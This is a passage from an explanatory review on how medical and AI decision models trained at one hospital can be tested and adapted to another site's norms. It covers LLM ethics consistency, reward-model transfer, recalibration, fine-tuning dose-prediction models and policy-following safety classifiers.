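In January 2026, the researchers gave each of 12 language models every case ten times. They measured variation by entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the share of responses giving one of the two answers. Entropy is 0 when all answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. The median entropy across the cases was 0 for 11 of the 12 models and 0.855 for the physicians as a group, equivalent to a split of 18 to 7. The models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians most.

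This compares one model with a group of people, and a single physician who answered the same case ten times might also be consistent. Still, Hospital B can't discover the range of reasonable opinion by asking one model repeatedly. Reading the model's explanations would not help much either, because they usually included values on both sides even when the recommendation never changed.

Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) found similar consistency in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, which gave five models 60 yes-or-no dilemmas three times each. All three answers matched in 85 to 100% of cases, depending on the model, although the researchers had chosen a setting that reduces random variation. Different models agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.55), so B's choice of model would affect the advice it receives.

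*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and models chose which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. People chose the less popular patient in 17% of their answers, while the models did so in 0.2 to 6%. A hospital that relies on one model may therefore overlook minority views, much as it would if it trained a model on majority votes. The models' choices also sometimes differed from the majority's. When two patients differed only in their number of dependent family members, one model favoured the patient with fewer, while most people favoured the one with more.

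### Whether the models' priorities resemble the physicians'

The table shows the priorities that Chandak and colleagues inferred for the physicians as a group, for individual physicians and for four of the models.

| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All physicians together | 44% | 29% | 15% | 13% |
| Lowest and highest physician | 17–81% | 6–64% | 1–38% | 1–41% |
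| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 36% | 22% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21% | 22% | 53% | 5% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 29% | 16% | 11% | 45% |
| GPT 5.2 | 6% | 68% | 12% | 14% |

The researchers calculated how far each model's priorities were from those of the physicians as a group, and compared this with the distances for individual physicians. Eight of the 12 models were no further away than 95% of the physicians. The other four, including GPT 5.2, gave autonomy a share of only 6 to 13%.

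This test is lenient, because a model can be close enough overall to pass and still differ from every physician on one principle. Claude Opus 4.5 passed even though it gave nonmaleficence a larger share than any physician did, and no physician gave it more than 38%. Six of the 12 models gave autonomy a smaller share than any physician did. The physicians' range is probably also too wide, because each physician's priorities are estimated from only 50 answers, so some will look extreme by chance.

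Even a model within the range could be a poor choice for B. Patients at a hospital see doctors with different priorities and can ask for a second opinion, but a hospital that uses one model for everyone applies the same priorities each time.

### Limits of the inferred priorities

The physicians were volunteers, recruited mainly through academic medical centres in the United States. Their priorities are not a standard for a hospital elsewhere, so B should have its own consultants answer the dilemmas and then compare the model's answers with theirs.

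The tags are also uncertain. Eight physicians retagged the options without seeing the original tags, and pairs of them agreed 59% of the time on average. Most disagreements were about whether an option affected a principle at all, rather than whether it promoted or violated it. When the researchers recalculated the priorities with the new tags, the top principle stayed the same for only six of the 12 models, and the full ranking for only two. The order of the models by distance from the physicians changed much less. B could therefore use the test to compare how close several models are to its consultants, but should be wary of claims such as "this model puts justice first".

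Differences in factual beliefs can still affect the results. In the case of the premature baby, two doctors with the same values may choose differently because one thinks severe disability is more likely. VALUEPRISM would attribute the difference to their values. B could reduce this problem by adding agreed probabilities to the cases.

The format leaves out much of what doctors do in practice, such as gathering more information, consulting a colleague or negotiating with the family. The results do not depend much on wording, however. When the researchers rephrased the sentences that carried the values, three models departed from their usual answer less than 9% of the time, compared with 3% when the text stayed the same. Reversing the values, for example by changing which treatment the patient wanted, raised this to 23%.

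A model's priorities can also change when its developer updates it. Chandak and colleagues repeated the test in July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol, a successor to GPT 5.2. Autonomy's share had risen from 6% to 12%, and the model now fell just inside the physicians' range. Its usual recommendation had changed in six of the 50 cases. B would need to repeat the test after each update.

### Moving a model toward one doctor's preferences

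If the model's priorities differ from B's, B may try to change them. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Kohane, 2024) tested the simplest way, putting examples of the desired decisions in the prompt. Kohane, who also co-wrote the VALUEPRISM study, imagined a doctor with one free appointment tomorrow and two patients who need it. GPT-4o wrote short descriptions of patients, and Kohane decided whom to see first in 200 random pairs. Three chatbots judged the same pairs three times, first without help and then with Kohane's decisions on 100 other pairs as a guide.

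Kohane summarised the effect in an Alignment Compliance Index:

ACI = (C_after − C_before) + λ(P_after − P_before)

C is the average kappa between the chatbot and the expert. P is the average kappa between the chatbot's own runs, so it measures consistency. λ sets how much consistency counts, and Kohane used λ = 1.

| | C before | C after | P before | P after | ACI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.26 | −0.14 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
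| Gemini Advanced | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.01 | −0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.09 | −0.16 | −0.37 |

The examples brought GPT-4o closer to Kohane but moved the other two chatbots further away. Even GPT-4o's gain of 0.09 was smaller than the usual variation between its runs. The chatbots gave inconsistent answers so often that much of their disagreement with Kohane may have been noise.

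The index can also be high after a change that lowers agreement. In another test, Kohane told the chatbots to choose the patient who would gain more quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines length and quality of life. GPT-4o's agreement with Kohane fell from 0.17 to 0.09, but its three runs now gave identical answers, and its index was 1.07, the highest in the study. B should therefore look at agreement and consistency separately.

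Kohane also changed the norm while keeping the patients the same. The patients came from three groups with increasingly serious conditions, and the first norm was to see the sicker group first. On 20 pairs, Claude agreed with this norm perfectly without any examples. The second norm gave priority to anyone with eye pain. Claude's kappa fell to 0.31 and stayed there when it was given 81 examples that followed the new norm. With the examples, GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.25 to 0.17, and Gemini's rose from almost zero to 0.08.

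These chatbots had apparently learned the ordinary medical norm from their training and could not infer an unusual local one from examples. The test used only 20 pairs, and newer models may do better. Hospital B could easily repeat the test with its 10% rule. It should also ask its own expert to judge some cases twice, to measure occasion noise.

### Reward models on other datasets

Developers often train a reward model on one group's comparisons and then use it to score responses for many other people. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how well such models transfer between six datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They mainly studied weak-to-strong training, where a small model learns from a dataset's labels and then labels new examples for a larger model. For comparison, they also trained the larger model directly on the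 original labels. The table shows how often one of these directly trained models, with 8 billion parameters, picked the preferred response.

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 18 points lower on Anthropic Helpful than on its own dataset, partly because Anthropic Helpful is harder. Even a model trained on Anthropic Helpful scored only 72.6% on it. It is fairer to compare the two models on that same dataset, where the loss is about 12 points. Measured this way, the average loss across all the datasets and two families of models was 5.2 points. Ordinary weak-to-strong training increased it to 6.4. Le and colleagues reduced that to 5.5 by keeping the larger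 model's internal representations close to what they were before training.

Training on the target's own data did not always give the best score. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the model trained on its own data scored 89.3%, while one trained on another harmlessness dataset scored 96.5%. The drop in score when a model is tested on another group's data therefore can't be a simple measure of how far apart the two groups' values are.

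The datasets differed in much besides values. Prompts averaged 565 tokens (words or parts of words) in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic Helpful, and preferred responses averaged 389 and 56 tokens, respectively. People labelled both of these datasets, but GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate these causes.

### Reward models and a stated style

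A second benchmark, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), changes what the user asks for. Language models wrote four responses to each of 1,097 questions, varying features such as formality, length and technicality, and then wrote a separate prompt to suit each response. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation that would suit teenagers at a safety workshop. A good reward model should give the highest score to a different response for each prompt.

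Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models without retraining them. The best picked the right response from a pair 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best at choosing among four responses was a large language model that ranked them. It was right 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, but it gave the same ranking for three paraphrases of a prompt only 16% of the time. The best specialised reward model did almost as well at choosing among four and was consistent 58% of the time.

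These failures concern style. The researchers checked that the answers to mathematics and coding questions were correct, so the reward models did not have to choose between competing ethical standards. Still, a hospital that plans to write its norms into the prompt should be cautious if a reward model often fails to follow a plain request for a short, formal answer.

### Reward models and cultural norms

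Two further studies tested knowledge of norms in particular cultures. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, built a benchmark of 8,576 prompts covering ten cultures and four areas: everyday knowledge, values, safety and language. For each prompt, the reward model has to choose the one suitable response out of four. The best model scored 76.5% on average. Safety was the easiest area and values the hardest.

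The researchers then altered some responses to find out what the scores depended on. They changed either the cultural content or only the wording, for example by rephrasing the text or removing the culture's name. Changes in content affected the best reward models' scores more than changes in wording did, while the reverse was true of weaker models. A weaker model could therefore give a response a high score just because it mentions the right country.

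On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of the benchmark, one language model improved from 62.6% to 78.8% after Zhang and colleagues trained it to write out cultural criteria before judging. Another group's method improved from 54.6% to 75.5% after it was retrained on comparable data. This suggests that much of the gain came from more relevant data rather than the written criteria.

The benchmark has an important limit as a test of norms. Most of its wrong answers came from language models given references from a mismatched culture, so a reward model can often succeed by knowing facts about each culture. Each question also has a single correct answer, which leaves no room for disagreement within a culture.

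*CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts that describe a social situation without stating the norm that applies. The researchers turned 1,636 recorded norms into 4,192 of these prompts, covering 19 cultures, and used most of them to train reward models. To test a reward model, they had it choose the best of 16 responses from the same language model, then rated its choices with a separate, benchmark-specific method.

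| How the response was chosen | NormCompass (1 to 5) | CultureForest |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.60 | 56.9 |
| CRISP, 4 billion parameters | 3.92 | 60.2 |
| Seven general reward models | 3.60–3.83 | 54.5–56.2 |

NormCompass comes from the same process as CRISP's training data, so an advantage for CRISP on it is unsurprising. CultureForest is a separate benchmark, although Yuan and colleagues used only the cultures that their training data covered. On CultureForest, all seven general reward models did worse than random choice. They also did worse when choosing among 16 responses than among eight, so more options gave them more chances to pick a response that sounded good but was unsuitable.

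Using a general reward model to train a small language model had a larger effect. The language model's CultureForest score fell from 56.2 to 24.0 while its NormCompass score rose, so testing only on NormCompass would have missed the drop. With CRISP as the reward model, both scores rose slightly.

CRISP learned from an automatic evaluator that was given the recorded norm. The evaluator agreed fairly well with human raters, but its scores measure only how well a response follows the recorded norm, which people in that culture may no longer follow or may disagree about.

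### Separating new cases from new norms

The studies changed different things between training and testing, or between one test and the next.

| Test | Prompts or cases | Norm or preference |
|---|---|---|
| Kohane's eye-pain rule | Same patients | Changed |
| Le and colleagues | Different topics, lengths and styles | May have changed |
| Zhou and Li | Different wording | Preferred style changed, as the prompt stated |
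| Zhang and colleagues | Different cultures and languages | Changed, along with the facts needed |
| Yuan and colleagues | Different social situations | Changed, without the prompt stating it |

Only the eye-pain test isolates a change of norm. In the other tests, accuracy could have fallen largely because the prompts were unfamiliar. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's reward models lost up to ten points of accuracy when only the mix of answers changed, so the average loss of five points between Le and colleagues' datasets could have occurred even if all their labellers had the same values.

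Hospital B can separate the effect of different patients from the effect of different consultants by asking consultants from both hospitals to judge the same cases. Suppose a model trained at A matches A's consultants on 90% of A's patients and 84% of B's patients, but matches B's consultants on only 70% of B's patients. The change of patients accounts for a drop of 6 points and the change of consultants for a further 14. The 14-point drop may reflect different norms, different estimates of risk or less consistent judgments at B, so B would still have to ask the consultants for risk estimates and have them judge some cases twice. But B would know that training the model on more of B's patients, with labels from A's consultants, could not remove that drop.

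### Opinions on unrelated topics

A model might also pick up labellers' opinions on matters that their labels don't cover. Researchers tested this using ratings of chatbot responses by people from the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. They left out conversations in which people had been asked to discuss values or controversies. For each country, they trained a separate copy of a small language model on about 600 comparisons, then gave the copies questions from international opinion surveys.

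If opinions carried over, each copy should have matched its own country best. On a scale from 0 to 1, the American and British copies matched their own countries about 0.02 better than the other countries on average. The Mexican copy matched its own country about 0.02 worse, and the Chilean copy 0.03 worse. All four differences were small enough to be due to chance. Every copy matched American and British opinion better than Chilean or Mexican opinion, which suggests that the original model's leanings affected the copies' opinions more than the new training did.

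The American and British copies differed slightly in style. The American copy used more colons and the British copy more question marks, but a classifier used to tell their answers apart was right only 53% of the time.

The experiment provides no evidence that neutral ratings carry a country's opinions, but it could easily have missed a modest effect. The model had only half a billion parameters, and 600 comparisons is far fewer than the tens of thousands in datasets such as UltraFeedback. If Hospital B is worried about a model's opinions on another subject, such as how to treat patients who can't pay, it should test the model on that subject instead of relying on where the labellers came from.

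## Adapting the model to the new site's norms

Once Hospital B knows why the model's outputs differ from its consultants' judgments, it can choose a fix for the cause. The table lists six fixes, roughly from the least work to the most thorough.

| What differs at Hospital B | Repair | What B needs |
|---|---|---|
| How often patients die or return | Recalibrate the risk estimates | The frequency of these outcomes at both hospitals |
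| How much risk is acceptable | Apply B's own threshold | Reliable risk estimates |
| How many consultants follow each norm | Reweight A's consultants | A record of who made each of A's decisions, and the share of B's consultants who follow each norm |
| A style of practice that is hard to put into words | Fine-tune the model | Some local judgments |
| A rule that staff can write down | Put the rule in the model's instructions | A clear rule, and a model that follows it |
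| The information recorded, the options available or most of the norms | Train a new model | Many local judgments |

Recalibrating the model and changing the threshold are also less likely to teach it B's mistakes, because they do not train it on B's decisions.

### Recalibrating the risk estimates

Suppose A's model estimates risks instead of copying decisions, and gives one patient a 10% risk of death or return. At Hospital A, 6% of patients have this outcome, but at Hospital B only 3% do. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, gives the standard correction, which is simplest to write in odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 10% risk has odds of 0.1/0.9 = 0.111. The correction is

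odds at B = odds at A × [q_B / (1 − q_B)] / [q_A / (1 − q_A)]

where q_A and q_B are the shares of patients who have the outcome at each hospital. For this patient, the odds at B are 0.111 × (0.03/0.97) / (0.06/0.94) = 0.054. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability, 5.1%.

Halving the risk would give almost the same answer here, but this shortcut fails for high risks. If the outcome's frequency were 3% at A and 6% at B, doubling a 60% risk would give 120%, while the odds formula would give 76%.

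The formula assumes label shift, which means that the proportions of patients who do well and badly may differ between the hospitals, but the mix of patient characteristics within each group is the same at both. This assumption would fail if most bad outcomes at A came from heart failure and most at B from infections. Tasche shows that under label shift the model must rank patients equally well at both sites. If the AUROC is clearly lower at B than at A, the assumption is false, although an equal AUROC does not prove it true.

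B's frequency of bad outcomes isn't enough to determine the correction, because several corrections can produce the same average. If B has fewer bad outcomes only because it sees fewer frail patients, and the model already takes frailty into account, then a patient with a given record has the same risk at both hospitals, and the 10% prediction should stay at 10%. B can check this by averaging the model's uncorrected predictions over patients whose outcomes it knows. If 3% of them did badly and the predictions also average 3%, the model needs no overall correction.

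If B has no outcome data yet, it can estimate the outcome's frequency from the model's scores on B's patients. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) studies this problem, again assuming label shift.

Recalibration does not remove the model's other errors. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that an error in the log odds stays the same size after the correction. If A's model doubles the true odds for the patient above, it reports a risk of 18.2% instead of 10%. The formula then gives 9.7% at B, where the correct risk is 5.1%.

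Correcting the odds also cannot resolve a clash of norms. The model that copies A's consultants perfectly assigns a probability of 100% to their keeping a patient with a 7% risk. That probability has infinite odds, so multiplying them by any correction leaves the advice at "keep". The assumption behind the formula also fails when the sites use different thresholds, because the patients B keeps are sicker on average than those A keeps.

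### Applying B's own threshold

If the estimates are reliable, B can leave them alone and change only the level of risk at which the model advises keeping a patient. Under Hospital A's 5% rule, the patient with a 10% risk would stay in intensive care. At Hospital B, the same patient's risk is 5.1%, and the 10% rule sends them to the ward. B needs both repairs to get this answer:

| Risk estimate used at B | With A's 5% threshold | With B's 10% threshold |
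|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected, 10% | Keep | Keep |
| Recalibrated, 5.1% | Keep | Discharge |

B could reach the same decisions without recalibrating by raising the threshold on the uncorrected estimates to 18.7%, which the formula converts to 10%. A hospital might find this threshold by trial and error, but the number would combine a fact about its patients with a choice about acceptable risk. If bad outcomes later became more common, or the hospital opened more beds, nobody would know how to adjust the 18.7%.

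In the hypothetical case, the obvious fix is to change the threshold. This requires a model that predicts outcomes, because A's decisions don't show how high each patient's risk was. B may therefore have to ask A for outcome records and a second model.

Some norms aren't thresholds. If B's staff never discharge anyone within a day of coming off a ventilator, B can add this as a separate rule that overrides the model's advice. The staff can then see which recommendations come from the estimated risk and which from the rule.

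### Reweighting A's consultants

When both hospitals have strict and lenient consultants but in different proportions, B can weight A's consultants to match its own mix, as described earlier. This needs no new training if A has a model for each group. *PSA-Net* (Balagopal, Morgan and colleagues, 2021) accounted for individual style in another task, outlining the area to irradiate after prostate surgery.

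Reweighting cannot reproduce B's 10% rule, because nobody at Hospital A follows it.

### Fine-tuning on local cases

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller set of local examples. Some of the most direct evidence on how many examples it takes comes from radiotherapy. Planners want a high dose of radiation throughout the tumour and low doses in the surrounding organs. These aims conflict, and hospitals balance them differently even when they follow the same guideline. A model trained on one hospital's past plans to predict the dose for a new patient also learns that hospital's balance.

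In *Dose Prediction with Deep Learning for Prostate Cancer Radiation Therapy*, Norouzi Kandalan, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained a model on 108 plans in the most common style at one hospital. They then adapted it to three other styles at the same hospital, using 14, 17 and 29 plans, and to an outside hospital's style, using 20 plans. They froze the first half of the network, assuming that this half recognises anatomy, and retrained the second half to learn the new way of distributing the dose.

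The researchers measured how well the predicted and actual dose regions overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the internal styles allowed more radiation in the tops of the thigh bones to protect the bladder and rectum. With 17 local plans, the average overlap for this style rose from 0.80 to 0.87. For the outside hospital, it rose from 0.82–0.91 to 0.92–0.96, depending on the dose level. The table shows the average errors in predicted dose at the outside hospital.

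| Outside hospital | Error before adaptation | Error after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Target area, average dose | 6.9% | 1.6% |
| Bladder, average dose | 7.8% | 1.8% |
| Rectum, average dose | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| Rectum, maximum dose | 5.6% | 1.1% |

The results for the outside hospital come from 40 test patients. The results for the internal styles are much weaker evidence, because each style had only two to five test patients.

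Twenty discharge decisions may not be enough for Hospital B, because each is a single yes or no, whereas a radiotherapy plan gives the dose at hundreds of thousands of points in the body. The outside hospital also used an automated planning program, which probably made its plans more consistent than the decisions of a group of consultants. If 15% of B's patients fall between 5% and 10%, only about three of 20 ordinary cases would show the model how B's rule differs from A's. B would do better to choose cases in that range deliberately.

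Later studies suggest that the advantage of starting from another hospital's model shrinks as local data accumulate. Gallego, Ambroa and colleagues (2024), in *Breast radiotherapy planning*, took a model trained on 204 patients at one Barcelona hospital and fine-tuned it on 90 patients at another, which used a more complex technique. They also trained a new model on those 90 patients alone. The fine-tuned model's average error was 1.3% for the heart dose and 1.2% for the lung dose, compared with 1.6% and 1.5% for the new model. These gaps are small relative to the variation between patients. The case for fine-tuning is clearer when there are fewer patients. *Enhanced dose prediction for head and neck cancer artificial intelligence‐driven radiotherapy* reports choosing it because a large model trained from scratch on so few patients would probably have learned chance patterns.

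Gallego and colleagues also found a reason to be careful with local labels. For 30 patients, they had staff prepare plans with both the simpler and the more complex technique, and asked an independent physicist to choose between them. The hospital's original choice matched the physicist's for only half of the patients, while a rule that applied the hospital's written dose limits to the model's predictions matched for 90%. The comparison is biased towards the rule, because the physicist used the same limits. But the result still shows how far a hospital's past decisions can depart from its own stated criteria, and fine-tuning on those decisions would have trained the model to reproduce the departures.

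### Changing the settings of a radiotherapy model

Retraining is not always necessary. Besouw, van Acht and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-centre evaluation of deep learning based radiotherapy planning*, tested a Dutch hospital's breast cancer model at three other hospitals. The software predicts a dose, then searches for machine settings that come close to it, giving different weights to different goals. With the original hospital's weights, 15 of 45 plans met all the clinical goals, compared with 25 of the 45 plans staff had made by hand.

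The researchers then adjusted the weights by trial and error on 12 patients, three from each of the four hospitals, and left the prediction model unchanged. On 48 other patients, 28 of the software's plans met all the goals, compared with 30 of the manual plans. This second group included patients from the original hospital, so the different patients may explain part of the improvement. All four hospitals also judged plans by the same Dutch criteria. The study shows that a few local cases can fix a technical mismatch, but it provides less evidence about hospitals with different preferences.

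Some models need no adaptation, while others need more than new settings. *An International Inter-Consortium Validation of Knowledge-Based Plan Prediction Modeling* reports that most of ten breast cancer models from one country predicted lung doses well for patients in another. By contrast, *A comparative assessment of deep learning and knowledge-based dose prediction models* describes a prostate model, trained on outside data, whose predictions exceeded the local dose limits for the urethra and for arteries that affect sexual function. The training data had probably not included these structures, so the model never learned to protect them. A hospital cannot correct this by adjusting the balance between organs.

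Newer systems let the hospital state its preferred balance. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Any2Any 3D Diffusion Models with Knowledge Transfer*, wrote the preferences as a scorecard that awards points for covering the tumour and sparing each organ. After ordinary training, they trained the model further to increase its plans' scores. To prevent it from raising scores in undesirable ways, they penalised plans that broke strict dose limits or differed greatly from the reference dose. The average score on test plans rose from 135.4 to 137.6, while the average dose error stayed at 1.93 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation).

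The model was trained to raise this score, so the rise shows that the method works as intended but not that patients would do better. The scorecards came from published templates, and nobody tested whether two hospitals with conflicting scorecards would each get the plans they wanted. A hospital that changed its scorecard would have to retrain the model. *Automatic Treatment Planning for Radiation Therapy* notes the same drawback in similar methods, although those methods need only tens of patients for training instead of hundreds.

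In *Demo*, Gao, Arberet and colleagues (2025) avoid retraining by giving planners sliders that control how uniform the tumour dose is and how well each organ is protected. During training, they set the sliders at random and penalised predictions that did not match the settings. In a demonstration on one patient, putting organ protection first lowered the average dose in 13 of 16 organs. The spinal cord, for example, received 14.6 gray instead of 16.3.

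Boyer-Chammard, Vauclin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Dose Manifold*, object to fitting a model to one set of preferences per hospital, because clinicians within a hospital also differ. They trained a model on 900 plans from five centres in three countries. When using it, a planner can change how strongly the outlines of the tumour and the organs influence the prediction. Raising the influence of the organs reduced the highest spinal cord dose by 0.82 gray and the average dose to the salivary glands by 0.48 gray. It also lowered the minimum tumour dose by 0.53 gray, a trade-off the planner could see.

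This resembles the threshold in the discharge case, since one model can serve hospitals with different values. But it works only because the developers knew in advance which values would vary. A slider for organ protection would not help a hospital that disagreed about something else, such as how long a treatment session should take.

### Stating the norm in the model's instructions

A hospital can give a language model its norm in the prompt, at the time of use. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) tested this with invented medical emergencies in which somebody must decide whom to treat. In one, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief. Without further instructions, a model chose to treat the thief first because the thief's injuries were worse. When the prompt included an instruction to give weight to moral merit, the model chose the other person.

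The test covered six priorities, including fairness, following protocol and avoiding risk, each at a high or low level. A model that ignores the requested level gives the same answer in both cases, which explains why most scores without a stated priority were exactly 50%.

| Model | Average without a stated priority | Average with a stated priority | Risk aversion with a stated priority |
|---|---|---|---|
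| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 75.0% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.0% | 65.7% | 50.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 50.0% | 75.3% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48.6% | 74.1% | 62.5% |

Stating the priority clearly helped, but two of the models barely responded to instructions about risk, the value on which Hospitals A and B differ. All four models are now old, and current ones may do better. Hospital B would still have to test each norm separately, because a model can score well on average while ignoring one of them.

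Naming a group of people worked less well than naming a value. When Ravichandran and colleagues asked the largest Llama model to answer opinion surveys as someone with an income of at least $100,000 would, its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 56.4%. Its average accuracy across six such groups hardly changed. An instruction to "decide as a consultant at Hospital B would" may therefore do little if the model doesn't know what those consultants think.

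An older approach is to write norms in a formal language. *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2019) expresses a rule such as "a buyer must pay with cash" in terms of a role, an action and an object. Someone then specifies which robot is the buyer in a particular shop and which of its movements counts as paying. The same rule can guide robots in different shops without new training. A hospital could define "recently off a ventilator" once and connect it to its own records, but someone must still know the rule well enough to state it exactly.

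### Safety classifiers that read a policy

Safety classifiers check whether a request to an AI system, or the system's response, is acceptable. Their developers face Hospital B's problem repeatedly, because the companies that use the classifiers have different rules. A bank and a hospital, for example, may disagree about whether a chatbot should discuss drug doses.

Several classifiers released in 2026 therefore take the user's policy as input. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes one that turns each rule into a yes-or-no question and achieved an F1 score of 91.3% on a test with fine-grained categories. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes another that accepts a policy in ordinary prose and can write out its reasons, so staff can check whether it applied the right rule.

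The usefulness of a model that follows a written policy depends on how complete the policy is. The classifier in *SingGuard* (2026) receives a list of rules and reports which of them, if any, the content breaks. It must enforce a newly added rule, but may label a danger as safe if no rule covers it. This is what a company wants if it left the rule out on purpose. But a norm that nobody wrote down also has no effect. If B's consultants keep patients in hospital when they have nobody at home, but B's discharge policy doesn't mention this, a model that follows the policy will discharge these patients.

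A vague rule such as "Be civil", which Reddit communities apply differently, doesn't specify how strict to be, so a model given only the rule will enforce it with a strictness that reflects its training. Examples can show what the rule means in practice. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compares giving models the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky as instructions with giving it as examples. But examples also fail when a model keeps applying what it learned earlier, as Claude did with Kohane's eye-pain rule.

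One of the safety models in the Bluesky study comes with such a default, a built-in policy that it applies unless the user replaces it. Even with a new policy in place, what a classifier has learned to flag may differ from what that policy prohibits. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes a method that uses a classifier's internal state to predict when its verdict will conflict with the user's policy, and then corrects the verdict. Across two datasets of English exchanges, the method made all three classifiers follow the policy more closely without retraining, but agreement with human labels improved in only four of the six combinations of classifier and dataset.

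Hospital B can test for a persistent default by changing the policy but not the patient. It could give the model a patient with a stated risk of 7%, first under a 5% rule and then under a 10% rule. The advice should change from "keep" to "discharge". If it stays the same, the model is not applying at least one of the rules. B could then repeat the test without stating the risk, to find out whether the model can also estimate it. If the model follows the rule but estimates the risk poorly, B should calculate the risk with a separate, calibrated model and put the result in the prompt.

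### Training a new model

Training a new model from scratch makes sense when little of the old one is useful. The new hospital (B) may record different information, offer different treatments or disagree with the source hospital (A) about most cases. Gallego and colleagues' comparison suggests a practical test in which B trains one model on its own cases alone, fine-tunes A's model on the same cases, and compares both on its other patients. If the new model does as well as the fine-tuned one, A's model contributes little beyond the norms that B is trying to remove.

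A new model will still contain the inconsistencies and mistaken beliefs of B's consultants. B should therefore collect its labels with the precautions described earlier for Hospital A. Otherwise the next hospital that wants to use B's model will have the same difficulties.

### Learning only what the sites share

Another approach is designed to work without local labels. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, assume that people's preferences rest on concepts that stay the same across settings. Their method, DIAL, uses labelled comparisons from the source and unlabelled text from the target. One part of the model learns to distinguish source text from target text. The main language model learns to represent the two so similarly that the first part can't distinguish them, while a third part learns the source's preferences from the shared representation.

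DIAL did better than a reward model trained only on the source in all four of Wu and Choudhury's tests:

| Source and target | Ordinary reward model | DIAL |
|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% |
| Formal writing to informal internet posts | 67.1% | 70.3% |
| Ten labelled safety examples to the full dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Short arguments to long essays (correlation with human scores) | 0.508 | 0.556 |

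In the language test, DIAL saw no labels in the target language but often did about as well as a model trained on them. However, the Korean, Thai and Chinese data were translated from English Reddit posts, so the "correct" preferences were the same by construction. Informal posts and their formal versions also shared labels, so both tests changed the language or style of the text without changing the norm.

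DIAL did much less well on the essays, which came from a separate dataset with its own scores. It reached a correlation of 0.556, compared with 0.855 for a model trained on essay scores, and two simpler methods slightly outperformed DIAL. The essays were also longer and more complex than the arguments, so different marking standards may explain only part of the gap.

Wu and Choudhury prove a limit on the method's error at the target:

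ε_T(r, f) ≤ ε_S(r, f) + ½ K W(S, T)

Here r is the learned reward and f the true one. The errors ε_S and ε_T measure how often r and f disagree at the source and the target. W is the distance between the two sites' cases, and K limits how quickly r can change from one case to a similar one. The same f appears on both sides of the bound, so the proof assumes one true reward for both sites. Unlike the Ben-David bound, this one has no extra term for sites that label the same case differently.

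That assumption is false for two hospitals with different rules. If A and B see the same mix of patients, their cases are already impossible to tell apart, so DIAL has nothing to adjust and learns A's 5% rule. B's unlabelled records would look the same whether its threshold were 5%, 10% or 50%, so no method that uses only those records and A's labels could determine B's threshold. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge this limit with an example about fruit and vegetables, in which DIAL learns the wrong reward if the target reverses the labels.

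The approach could still be useful to Hospital B for a narrower purpose. If B's doctors write their notes in another language or with different abbreviations, a method like DIAL might help A's model estimate risk from those notes. B would then apply its own threshold to that estimate.

### When to test again

A repaired model can become outdated when B's norms change. B should repeat its local test whenever it changes a written rule, opens or closes beds, replaces many of its consultants or installs a new version of the model, and whenever a new national guideline comes out. *Retrospective Analysis of a WashU-Based Knowledge-Based Planning (KBP) Model* describes how a cancer centre in Guatemala adapted breast radiotherapy models from Washington University in St. Louis between 2022 and 2024, adding 297 local cases. The centre's staff later checked 84 plans from 2025 against American guidelines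 for 2026. A plan could fail such a check even if it followed earlier local practice perfectly.

Norms can also change without anyone announcing it, so B needs a regular check. Suppose the repaired model agrees with B's consultants 85% of the time, and each month B compares the two on 100 new cases. Agreement would fall below 78% by chance in about 2% of months, so B could reasonably set an alarm to go off below that level. If the consultants quietly went back to a 5% rule, and 15% of patients fell between the two thresholds, agreement would drop to about 75%. The alarm would have about a three in four chance of going off in the first month.

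The comparison needs fresh judgments from consultants who have not seen the model's advice. Many monitoring systems track only changes in the patients or in the model's scores, and both can stay the same when a norm changes. *Regime-Conditional Verification* includes a more suitable step for safety classifiers, in which the user responds to an alarm by testing any update against the written policy before adopting it. This works if the policy is current.

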